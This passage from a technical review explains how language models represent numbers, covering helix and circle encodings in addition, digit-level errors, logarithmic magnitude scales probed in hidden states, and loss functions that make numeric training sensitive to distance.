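Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the two ideas, a line for the value and circles for the digits. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. In their account, a model's hidden state for a number *a* is approximately a matrix multiplied by nine quantities. The first is *a* itself, and the other eight are

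cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair describes a circle that *a* goes round once every T steps. A line and one circle together make a helix, on which numbers go round as they climb. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix. Levy and Geva's circles each represent one digit, but these represent the whole number, so the position on the circle of period 100 shifts slightly each time *a* increases by 1. The table shows where 39 and 40 fall on the circles, with 89 for contrast.

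| Term | 39 | 40 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 39 | 40 | 89 |
| Circle of period 100 | 140.4° | 144° | 320.4° |
| Circle of period 10 | 324° | 0° | 324° |
| Circle of period 5 | 288° | 0° | 288° |
| Circle of period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |

The line and the circle of period 100 put 39 next to 40, so a little noise would be enough to confuse them. The circle of period 2 keeps them apart because it puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides. Since 39 and 89 both end in 9, they fall at the same point on each of the three shorter circles, and the model needs the line or the circle of period 100 to tell them apart.

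In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) observed Llama 3.1 8B using the short circles. When they switched off two neurons that respond to whether a sum is odd or even, the model shifted some probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

The circle of period 10 does not by itself order the digits by size. It puts 9 at 324 degrees, 36 degrees from both 8 and 0. The next step after 9 returns to 0, so "further round" cannot mean "larger". To compare the tenths digits of 9.9 and 9.11, a model would have to learn separately that the position for 9 represents a larger digit than the position for 1, or rely on something like the line.

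The circles account for most of the helix's effect on addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the hidden state of the first number with one for a different number, and measured how far this raised the model's score for the new total. The different number's real hidden state raised the score by 8.34, the full helix by 7.21, and the circles without the line by 6.83. A smooth curve with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. But when the model had to multiply by 1.5 or divide by 5, a general-purpose summary of the hidden state, also with nine components, worked better than the helix. GPT-J also seems to represent numbers from 100 upwards differently, so the helix is established only for numbers with one or two digits.

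Adding numbers by their positions on a line requires those positions to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99, and it accounted for 99.7% of the variation. When they used positions on this line to add numbers with totals below 100, fewer than 20% of the answers were right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

Numbers on a circle can be added by adding their angles. For 39 + 40, the circle of period 10 gives 324° + 0° = 324°, so the total ends in 9. The circle of period 100 gives 140.4° + 144° = 284.4°, the position of 79. Even if noise shifted the second angle by a few degrees, the first would still distinguish 79 from 78 and 80. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the layers in GPT-J that turn the helices of the two numbers into a helix for their total, but could not isolate the exact calculation.

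Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that together compute the total on each circle. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%. The model uses the same neurons to work out which month is six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later turns 14 into February.

### Why a single digit goes wrong

Circles that repeat every ten numbers could also explain GPT-J's errors in addition. When the model gave a wrong number as the answer to a sum, it was exactly 10 too low 45.7% of the time and exactly 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that errors of −10 were no more common in sums that needed a carry, so a failure to carry probably doesn't explain them. They also found that the scores GPT-J gives to all possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right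 answer also score highly.

Feucht and colleagues caused a similar error in the hundreds digit. They copied part of the hidden state from the question about August into an ordinary addition prompt. As expected, this raised the probability of 14, but it also raised the probability of 114, which was sometimes the higher of the two. They suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds when it counts months, because those totals are always small.

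Carrying may matter more in longer sums. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) assumes that models generally add each pair of digits correctly, so wrong digits come mainly from wrong carries. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar account for ten-digit sums, in which noise pushes the carry over a threshold and makes a digit wrong by one. This would fit the errors that Singh and Strouse found at the ends of tokens, where carries arrive. This explanation and the one for GPT-J can both be right, since GPT-J wrote each total as one token and had nothing to carry between tokens. In both cases, the typical result is a number with one wrong digit.

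### Patterns that a model cannot use

A periodic pattern in a model's vectors does not prove that the model can tell the digits apart. *Convergent Evolution* measures how strongly the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999, taken in order, repeat at each period. Every pretrained model in the study, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, has peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and so do older word vectors such as GloVe. The same peaks appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others. A peak in the embeddings may therefore reflect only how common the numbers are.

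Two networks trained on the same 10 billion tokens differed in how well a probe could read a number's last digit from their embeddings. One was a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The other was an LSTM, an older type that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The probe scored 85 on the Transformer's embeddings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It did no better than chance on the LSTM's embeddings, even though they had the stronger pattern at period 10. Adding connections that let information skip layers raised the LSTM's score to 39.

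A theorem in *Convergent Evolution* explains how this can happen. If the embeddings have no pattern at period 10, no linear probe can read the last digit from them. But the reverse does not hold. However strong the pattern is, there are embeddings that have it and on which the best linear probe barely beats guessing. The proof constructs an example in which each number gets a single position on a line:

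position = A × (last digit) + B × (the number without its last digit)

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, 39 is at 45.09 and 89 is at 45.24, while 40 is at 0.12. The numbers form ten tight groups, one for each last digit, which a probe can easily separate. If B rises to 31, 39 moves to 138 and its nearest neighbour is 43, at 139. Numbers ending in 9 are still 5 higher on average than numbers ending in 8, so the periodic pattern is as strong as before. But the groups now overlap so much that the best linear probe is right only about 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Much the same happens in the LSTM, where the differences between numbers with the same last digit obscure the pattern.

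Models learn usable digits largely from the contexts in which numbers appear. In one version of the training text, every number was replaced with a random one, preserving only how often each number occurred. The peaks remained, but the probe's score for the last digit fell to chance. Another version used realistic sequences of numbers from other documents, so they no longer matched the surrounding words. The score fell from 85.4 to 28.8.

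Splitting numbers into several tokens can even help a model learn their digits. *Convergent Evolution* also trained models only on addition, with tokens of up to three digits. Models that added numbers of up to nine digits learned embeddings from which a probe could read the last digit almost perfectly. When every number and every total fitted into one token, the probe stayed near chance. Unlike a sum that fits into one token, a longer sum forces the model to work with remainders, because a total such as 1,153 in one three-digit column has to become 153 with 1 carried over.

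### Recovering the exact value

If a model represents a number on several circles, a probe that combines them should recover the exact value. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built such a probe from waves of many periods. They tested it on Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all of which have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. The probe had to identify numbers it had not seen in training from their embeddings alone. It was almost always exactly right and did better than probes based on a straight line, logarithms or binary digits. Its accuracy dropped to zero when the embeddings were shuffled among the numbers, so it depended on structure in the original embeddings.

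For whole numbers up to 999, this refutes the strong claim that tokenisation keeps magnitude out of the model. The value is already present in the input to the first layer, in a form regular enough for a probe to estimate the value of numbers it was not trained on. Levy and Geva's result of under 1% does not contradict this, because their whole-value probe used only one circle.

OLMo 2 32B did not fit the pattern. Its embeddings are irregular and the probe did poorly on them, but the model got only 0.05% of its additions wrong. It must represent numbers in some other way, or build the pattern in later layers.

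Poor embeddings explain some errors in arithmetic, but usually not most of them. Numbers that the probe had misread appeared in 41% of OLMo 2 13B's wrong additions and about 1% of Llama 3 3B's. Kadlčík and colleagues also adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers that the probe had misread in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999). The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This small experiment shows that a badly stored number can cause mistakes, but the remaining errors suggest that the larger problem is how the model uses numbers it has stored well.

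Measurements usually appear in sentences and often take more than one token. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested hidden states from ordinary text, including medical and cooking texts with quantities and measurements. Wave-based probes recovered the numbers with more than 90% accuracy in most cases. For numbers that took several tokens, the team tried to recover the earlier tokens from the last token's hidden state. In a small Llama model, they recovered the second-to-last token 99% of the time, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. At three digits per token, three tokens hold nine digits, which is enough for most sensor readings.

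Decimals are still largely untested. Levy and Geva and Kadlčík and colleagues studied only whole numbers, though Levy and Geva expected their result to extend to fractions. Even if a probe found an 11 in the last token of 9.11, this would not show that the model treats it as 11 hundredths.

### What one wrong digit costs in a measurement

A typical sensor makes many small errors and few large ones. A model that gets single digits wrong is not more likely to make small errors than large ones, because the size of the error depends on which digit is wrong. If the four numbers in Levy and Geva's example were distances in metres that a vehicle had driven along a road, it would be 833 metres from its starting point. The answer 823 would put it 10 metres too far back, and 633 would put it 200 metres too far back.

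Decimals widen the range of errors that one wrong digit can cause. Suppose a vehicle's position is 211.47 metres and a model gets one digit wrong by one. The error is 0.01 metres if the last digit is wrong and 100 metres if the first is. If all five digits were equally likely to be wrong, the median error would be 1 metre, but the average would be about 22 metres, nearly all of it from the first digit. A model can therefore be accurate most of the time and still have a large average error.

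The largest errors are the easiest to catch, because a program can reject any position that the vehicle could not have reached since the last reading. An error of 1 metre may pass that check and still put a car in the wrong lane. Writing positions relative to a nearby point also reduces the largest errors. If the point is at 200 metres, a position of 211.47 metres becomes 11.47, and an error of one in the first digit shifts it by 10 metres instead of 100.

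## How models represent the approximate size of a number

Models seem to represent a number's approximate size as well as its digits, so they may not have to work out the size from the digits each time they need it. Several studies have found that hidden states represent numbers roughly in order, with small numbers spaced farther apart than large ones. People judge quantities in a similar way, so some researchers have used methods from psychology to study models.

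### Weber's law

Suppose a person lifting weights of about 100 grams needs a difference of 10 grams to feel which is heavier. With weights of about a kilogram, the same person will need a difference of about 100 grams. Weber's law states that the smallest difference a person can notice is a constant fraction of the quantity:

ΔS / S = k

S is the quantity, ΔS is the smallest noticeable difference, and k is the *Weber fraction*, which is 0.1 in this example. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can tell 100 dots from 120 at a glance, and 1,000 from 1,200, but not 1,000 from 1,020. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) puts the typical human Weber fraction for numbers between 0.10 and 0.25.

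A similar effect appears with written digits, even though people can compare those exactly. People are quicker to pick the larger of 1 and 9 than of 1 and 2, and quicker with 1 and 2 than with 8 and 9. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models by measuring the similarity of hidden states instead of reaction time. For the numbers 1 to 9, two numbers had more similar hidden states when the ratio between them was closer to 1.

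A logarithmic scale would produce this pattern, because the distance between two numbers on it depends only on their ratio:

distance = |log x − log y| = |log(x / y)|

On this logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. If noise affects every position equally, the smallest detectable difference is a fixed percentage of the number, as in Weber's law.

Models may develop such a scale because of their training text. Cacioli counted six million whole numbers up to 1,000 in web text and found that small numbers were much more common than large ones. In theory, a system with limited capacity should represent common values more finely, and for frequencies like these the best scale is roughly logarithmic. Cacioli did not test this explanation by training models on text with different number frequencies.

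### Number lines in the hidden states

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave models numbers from groups around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The prompts had the form "12=12, 95=95, 1003=1003, 104=", so the model only had to copy the last number. The team applied principal component analysis to the hidden states at the final equals sign. This method finds the line along which the hidden states vary most. It does not use the numbers' true values, so it cannot force the hidden states into numerical order.

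AlQuabeh and colleagues then measured how well the positions on this line preserved the order of the numbers, and by what factor the gaps between successive groups grew. With linear spacing, the gap from 100 to 1,000 would be ten times the gap from 10 to 100, so the factor would be 10. With logarithmic spacing, the gaps would be equal and the factor would be 1. A factor below 1 means that the model compresses large numbers even more than a logarithm does.

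| Model | Order preserved (1 = perfectly) | Growth factor of the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 |

None of the factors is near 10, but only some are close to 1, so "roughly logarithmic" is a more accurate description than "logarithmic". Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, because its line barely preserves the order. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used a method that does learn from the true values, they found a line in the same model with an order score of 0.93. The model therefore does represent the order, but not along the direction in which its hidden states vary most.

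The method that learns from the true values also made the spacing look less compressed, raising the growth factor in Llama 2 from 0.83 to 2.62. A probe trained to predict values finds the direction that fits them best, which can hide how the hidden states are spaced overall. This may be why Zhu and colleagues, who used linear probes, called the same kind of representation linear.

Larger numbers are also longer, so the models might have ordered the numerals just by length. AlQuabeh and colleagues checked this with strings of random letters of matching lengths. In Mistral and Pythia, the letter strings lined up by length almost as well as the numbers did, with an order score of 0.89. The line accounted for about twice as much of the variation among numbers as among letter strings, which suggests that the numbers had additional structure. But the numbers were grouped around powers of ten, and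 each group has its own typical length, so the test separates size from length poorly.

Cacioli separated the effect of a number's size from that of its digit count more carefully. The study placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in simple sentences, measured the distance between the hidden states for each of the 325 possible pairs, and tested which scale best predicted those distances. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, a logarithmic scale predicted them better than a linear one at all 16 upper layers tested. At the layers where the pattern was clearest in Llama, the logarithmic scale explained 83% to 88% of the variation in the distances, and the linear scale 14% to 32%. The number of digits also mattered, but it accounted for only 8% to 15% of the structure, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm of the number.

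The logarithmic scale also fitted best for durations from a second to a year, for distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres, and for numbers in a third model, Qwen2.5 7B. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) tested the numbers 1 to 100 in the language models inside seven systems that process both images and text. In four of them, including Qwen3 8B, a logarithmic scale explained about 95% of the variation along the main direction and a linear scale about 73%. Neither scale fitted well in the other three.

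Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) examined 17 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and found single neurons in every model whose activity follows a number's size. The best neuron in each model had a correlation of between 0.68 and 0.98 on numbers not used to select it. Some neurons became steadily more active as the number grew, while others peaked at a particular size. In Llama, Phi and Mistral, many of the neurons that peaked responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", so they were not just detecting particular digit tokens. These results extend the evidence for magnitude to much larger models, but not the evidence for logarithmic spacing.

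### Jumps at 10 and 100

The scale has a jump at 10, where numbers gain a second digit. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli tested whether numbers with different numbers of digits are further apart than their sizes alone would suggest. Across six models, the distances best fit a logarithmic scale plus a fixed extra distance for any pair with 10 between them, such as 8 and 12. Whether a pair crossed this boundary explained another 5% to 27% of the variation.

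The test used numbers from 4 to 20. On a purely logarithmic scale, the step from 9 to 10 would be about as large as the average step in that range, but in the models it was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average. The effect was stronger at 100, where adding the extra distance improved the fit 4 to 13 times as much as it did at 10. The effect was absent at 15 and negligible at 150, where the number of digits does not change.

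The jumps also appear in Llama 3, whose vocabulary has a single token for each of 9, 10, 99 and 100, so the tokeniser is not the only cause. The study found no jump around 22°C, where people might stop calling a temperature cold and start calling it hot, but the number of digits stays the same.

Despite the jumps, four of the models picked the larger of two whole numbers at least 99.9% of the time. They were more confident when the two numbers were on opposite sides of the boundary than when they were equally far apart on the same side. With measurements, a model may mistake a small change for a large one. A trolley moving from 9.9 to 10.02 metres crosses such a boundary, while one moving the same distance from 10.02 to 10.14 metres does not. The study used only whole numbers, so it is not known whether decimals have the same effect. Padding the positions to 09.90 and 10.02 would make them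 the same length.

### Which representations affect the answer

To test whether models use the logarithmic pattern, Cacioli shifted the hidden states of Llama and Mistral along the direction that best predicted a number's logarithm while the models compared quantities written in different ways, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". For comparison, Cacioli also shifted the hidden states by the same amount in random directions.

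In Llama, the logarithmic spacing was clearest at layer 23 of 32, but moving the hidden states there affected the answers barely more than a random change did. At layer 5, where the spacing was less clear, moving them had four times the effect of a random change, but still changed the probability of an answer by only about 3 percentage points. In Mistral, moving the hidden states also had a larger effect at an early layer than at the layer with the clearest spacing.

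These results give reason not to assume that a model compares numbers in the layers where the number line is easiest to see. They do not prove that the later layers ignore magnitude, because Cacioli changed the hidden states along a single direction, estimated from only 26 numbers, and a model could read size from other directions or from several combined.

A more detailed study traced how one model does use magnitude. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. They found the following steps in the middle layers:

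1. The model represents the size of each number along a direction of its own.
2. A component called an attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The two sizes are added together as vectors, so both remain readable.
3. Some neurons compare the numbers within limited ranges.
4. Neurons in the next layer combine these partial results into a single signal for which number is larger.

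Hindupur and colleagues tested this account by copying parts of the hidden state from one prompt into another. For example, if the first prompt compares 60 with 10 and the second compares 3 with 10, the model answers the second prompt with 3 after the copying, rather than 60. The copied parts therefore carried the information that the first number is larger, not the number itself.

The hidden states in this model also contained a curved pattern, but changing the represented sizes along a straight direction was enough to change the answer. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that this is the only way the model can reach its answer. The two numbers in the test always had different first digits and differed by at least 10, so a direction that represented only the tens would have been enough. The result is evidence that a model uses approximate size, but it does not show how the model tells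 apart numbers as close as 57 and 58.

When models compare measurements such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, their answers suggest that they weigh the numeral and the unit separately. Experiments on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and other models support this. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* reports that changing the parts of the hidden states that track the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units steered the answer most reliably. Changing the parts that track the two lengths on a common scale worked less well, although the models did represent the common scale to some extent.

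### The gap between representation and answer

Models that represent sizes in much the same way can still differ in how well they compare them. In the questions about quantities like "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama was 75% accurate when the quantities differed by 5% and 89% accurate when one was three times the other. Cacioli estimated Llama's Weber fraction at 0.20, within the human range. Mistral's was 0.53, above that range, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. For Qwen2.5, which Cacioli added later, the estimate was 0.18.

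The similarity to people is loose. The plausible range is 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and wider for Qwen2.5. Someone who needs a 20% difference to tell two quantities apart would hardly ever confuse one with another three times as large, but Llama got about one in ten comparisons at that ratio wrong.

When asked to compare two ordinary numerals, Mistral chose by their position in the question and scored 50%, although its hidden states spaced numbers logarithmically, as Llama's did. The version of Llama 3 without training to follow instructions had the same spacing and also scored 50% on the worded quantities. Cacioli concludes that models learn this logarithmic scale from ordinary text, and that later training determines whether they can use it to answer a question.

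Llama and Mistral performed at chance when they compared durations or distances in mixed units. Their hidden states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less alike than those for two different durations in the same unit. The models may therefore have failed at converting the units rather than at comparing the sizes. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version to test this but did not run it.

Yuchi and colleagues measured the gap with their mixed-notation questions, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, using numbers with two to nine digits. They gave each model one solved example, then recorded its answer to each question. Separately, they trained a probe to predict which number was larger from the hidden state at the end of the question.

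In seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes were right in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases, while the models answered correctly in only 50% to 70%. GPT-4.1 answered correctly in 94% of cases, but the researchers could not probe it because OpenAI does not release its hidden states. The last two columns of the table show the models' answers after fine-tuning.

| Model | Own answers | Probe | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a probe loss |
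|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

Some of the gap comes from a bias toward one answer position, which has little to do with numbers. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, which was also the correct choice in the solved example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama 2 always chose the first. Using five examples, with the correct answer in varied positions, removed this bias in both models and improved the results of all the models. The small models still did no better than chance when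 the two numbers differed by less than about 7%, while GPT-4.1 was right in 75% to 85% of those cases.

The comparison also favours the probes, because each one learned from 8,000 solved problems while the model was given a single example. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000 problems, their average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, close to the probes' average of 96%. The hidden states therefore contained the information before fine-tuning, and the models mainly needed training to turn it into an answer.

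The researchers then tried to improve the hidden states themselves. During fine-tuning, they attached a probe to a late layer and penalised the model when the probe picked the wrong number:

total loss = next-token loss + 0.02 × probe loss

This raised average accuracy by another 3.2 percentage points, to 94.8%. The gain was largest for the Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at 11 points, while Llama 3.1 became slightly less accurate. Among the seven models, those with better probe results in the first three layers also tended to answer more accurately. Both findings suggest that a better representation leads to better answers. But Yuchi and colleagues did not change the hidden states while a model was answering, so they did not show directly how it uses them.

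### How precisely a probe can read the size

Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes to read the logarithm of a single number from the hidden state of its last token. At the best layer of Mistral 7B, half of the readings were within 2.3% of the true value. A guess based only on a number's length and first digit would typically be off by about 5%. The hidden state therefore contains more information than the length and first digit, which is further evidence against the strong claim about tokenisation.

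The evidence from real text is weaker. On numbers in scientific papers, the linear probe's median error was 19%, worse than guessing from a number's length and first digit. Numbers in papers can be measurements, years, citations or section numbers. Yuchi and colleagues suspect that models represent these differently, and that one linear probe therefore cannot decode them all.

A probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation explained more than 99.8% of the variation in size for each. A probe trained only on decimals explained 56% of the variation on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% on decimals. The model may therefore represent the size of 570 and of 5.7 × 10² partly along different directions. Training on both notations lets a probe find what the two representations have in common, but the model does not necessarily use it.

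### How size and digits fit together

The logarithmic scale seems to conflict with the evidence that models represent each digit on a circle, partly because of the choice of tests. Of the 26 numbers Cacioli tested, every one above 9 except 15 ended in 0, so the study could hardly have detected a pattern in the last digit. Levy and Geva's test of a single circle counted near misses as failures, so it could not detect a representation of approximate size.

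Hidden states have thousands of components, so they can represent a number's size alongside its other properties. In Qwen2.5-Math, Hu and colleagues found that the direction separating odd from even numbers was almost at a right angle to the direction for size, so the model can change one without disturbing the other. Marjieh and colleagues trained two probes on the same hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B, one for how far apart two numbers are in size and one for how much their spelling differs, and found that the state reflected both. The line and circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark described also combine size with other properties, although their line was evenly spaced and covered only numbers below 100.

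If models represent both a number's approximate size and its digits, they could use the size to tell 833 from 83 and the digits to tell 833 from 823. This would also fit the contrast between same-notation and mixed-notation comparisons in Yuchi and colleagues' results. When both numbers are in the same notation, their digits line up and the models compare them without error. The digits of 5.7 × 10² and 580 do not line up, so a model has to convert one of the numbers or rely on approximate size. No study has yet shown that models use size and digits in this way.

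### What this means for sensor readings

Approximate size helps little with most sensor data because neighbouring readings are too similar. Yuchi and colleagues used their single-number probes to read the logarithm of each number in a pair, then picked the larger. This worked well for numbers that were far apart, became less accurate when they differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than guessing when the base-2 logarithm of their ratio was below 0.2, a difference of about 15%. The table shows how far below this limit the differences between some ordinary measurements are.

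| Pair of readings | Difference | Base-2 logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley at 9.9 and 9.11 metres | 8.7% | 0.12 |
| Room at 21.5 and 21.4°C | 0.5% | 0.007 |
| Latitudes 52.521° and 52.520°, about 111 metres apart | 0.002% | 0.00003 |

The limit applies to one kind of probe, not to the whole model. It is also coarser than the median error of 2.3% suggests, perhaps because that figure comes from the best layer of one model, while the limit describes all seven models. Probes that directly predicted which number was larger did better on close pairs, and much better in four of the seven models. The models themselves can compare close numbers in the same notation, presumably by using their digits. For sensor data, a model therefore has to get the digits right, because its approximate representation of size is too coarse to reveal a small mistake.

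Subtracting a baseline makes the relative differences larger. In tenths of a degree above 21°C, the two room temperatures become 5 and 4, which differ by 25%. None of these studies tested whether this improves a model's answers. Subtraction can also produce zero or negative readings, which a logarithmic scale can't represent. If the room cools to 20.9°C, for example, the reading becomes −1. Accelerations, voltages and positions relative to a vehicle also cross zero often. The studies of logarithmic spacing used positive numbers, most of them whole, so they don't show how models represent the size of such readings.

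## How models write a number, and why training ignores distance

To forecast the trolley's next position, a model has to read numbers and then write one. It writes the digits from left to right, so it has to choose the digit with the highest place value first.

### One token at a time

Suppose the trolley is about to reach 10.02 metres and the model writes numbers one digit at a time. At each step, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a token. It can take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*. The program adds the token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

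If the program picks "9" first, the model can't change it later, and the nearest two-decimal position it can still write is 9.99. If the program picks "1", a "0" has to come next, because a decimal point would put the trolley less than 2 metres along the rail. 9.98 and 10.02 are 4 centimetres apart, but they differ in every digit. A model that writes out its reasoning can correct the number later, but a program that reads only the first number will miss the correction.

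The model may estimate the whole number before it starts writing, and Dutulescu and colleagues train theirs to do so, but it still writes the digits in order. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) describes each digit as calculated partly from the digits already written. Its model needed many more passes through the training data to learn addition and multiplication in the normal order than in reverse. In reverse, each digit of the answer depends only on input digits of the same or lower place value. The normal order suits forecasts better because they involve no carrying, and each new digit narrows the range left by the earlier ones.

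Early choices also affect later numbers in the same answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write 20 solutions to an optimisation problem, each a list of decimals. The first solutions influenced the rest, so a single run could miss some of the best trade-offs. They therefore ran the model four times and merged the results.

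### Why 8 and 1 cost the same

During training, the model does not continue from its own digits. It receives the correct text up to each point and gives probabilities for the next token. The usual penalty, *cross-entropy loss*, depends only on the probability of the correct token:

loss = −log(probability of the correct token)

Suppose the correct digit is 9. Model A splits its probability evenly between 9 and 8, and model B splits it evenly between 9 and 1.

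| Model | Cross-entropy loss | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| A: 9 or 8 | −log 0.5 = 0.69 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| B: 9 or 1 | −log 0.5 = 0.69 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 |

Both models have the same loss, although model B's expected error is eight times as large. The loss also does not depend on place value. If the 9 stands for hundredths of a metre, the expected errors are 0.5 and 4 centimetres. If it stands for hundreds of metres, they are 50 and 400 metres, but the loss is still 0.69.

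A model trained this way can still learn from many examples which values are close. Suppose that in similar situations the trolley ends up at 9.8 metres half the time and at 9.9 the other half. Model A's average loss for the last digit is then 0.69, while model B's is infinite because it gives the 8 no probability. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each digit occurs. Repeated measurements tend to be close together, so the model learns to give nearby values some probability. But because the loss ignores distance, the model has to learn from the data that 8 is a likelier alternative to 9 than 1 is, which makes training less efficient.

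### The probability of a whole number

Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, defend digit-by-digit output on the grounds that the digits together define a full probability distribution. Take a quantity between 0 and 1, written to three decimals. The probability that the model writes 0.642 is the product of three probabilities, each of which depends on the digits before it:

P(0.642) = P(6) × P(4 after 6) × P(2 after 64) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

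This figure depends on the number of decimals, since a finer scale divides the same probability among more numerals. Dividing by the width of the interval removes that effect and gives a *density*. If 0.642 stands for every value from 0.642 up to 0.643, the interval is 0.001 wide:

density = 0.09 / 0.001 = 90

A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has a density of 1 everywhere in that range, so the model assigns values near 0.642 a probability 90 times as high as a uniform distribution would.

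When a model writes 0.642, each digit selects one tenth of the remaining interval. The 6 narrows the range to 0.6–0.7, the 4 to 0.64–0.65 and the 2 to 0.642–0.643. Three successive choices among ten digits can describe a histogram with 1,000 bars without a separate output for each bar. LLMTime, a method for forecasting with language models, interprets digits in the same way.

A distribution like this can have two peaks. Suppose the trolley always stops at either 2 metres or 8 metres, equally often. A system that must output a single value and minimise the average squared error will predict 5 metres, where the trolley never stops. Its squared error is always 9, whereas predicting 2 metres would give squared errors of 0 and 36 equally often, an average of 18. A model that writes digits can instead give "2" and "8" a probability of one half each.

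### Adding distance to the loss

The best-known way to make the loss sensitive to distance is the *number token loss* of Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*. It adds a penalty at every position where the correct token is a number:

total loss = cross-entropy + 0.3 × sum of (probability of each digit × its distance from the correct digit)

For models A and B, the sum is the expected error in the table above, so their total losses are 0.84 and 1.89. Another version of the penalty compares the average predicted digit with the correct one, but errors can cancel out in that average. If the correct digit is 4 and a model splits its probability evenly between 0 and 8, the average is 4 and the penalty is zero.

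Zausinger and colleagues tested the loss mainly on T5, an older Google model. The accuracy of a version with 220 million parameters rose from 64% to 75% on a large set of maths questions, and from 37% to 43% on questions harder than those in training. A version with 3 billion parameters improved from 13.5% to 17.7% on school maths problems. The extra term slowed the loss calculation by only about 1%. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of households' economic behaviour, also found that the loss improved numeric and probability predictions compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

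Results on newer models are more mixed. Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared the number token loss with plain cross-entropy and with their own loss, *SMMD*, in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model and task | Cross-entropy | Number token loss | SMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, school maths | 55.0 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
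| SmolLM3 3B, school maths | 67.8 | 64.1 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, school maths | 55.7 | 48.1 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, reading clocks | 46.4 | 68.7 | 74.3 |
| Ministral 3 3B, reading clocks | 82.4 | 89.2 | 97.6 |

The two models that did worse with the number token loss, SmolLM3 and Llama 3, have tokens for whole numbers up to 999. A wrong digit can be at most 9 away from the right one, but a wrong three-digit token can be hundreds away. Zausinger and colleagues had warned that such large distances might destabilise training, and recommended single-digit tokens. SMMD limits the effect of large distances by using a similarity that fades quickly:

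similarity = exp(−distance² / 8)

The similarity is 0.88 for numbers one apart and almost zero for numbers eight apart, so all wrong numbers more than a few units off count as about equally wrong.

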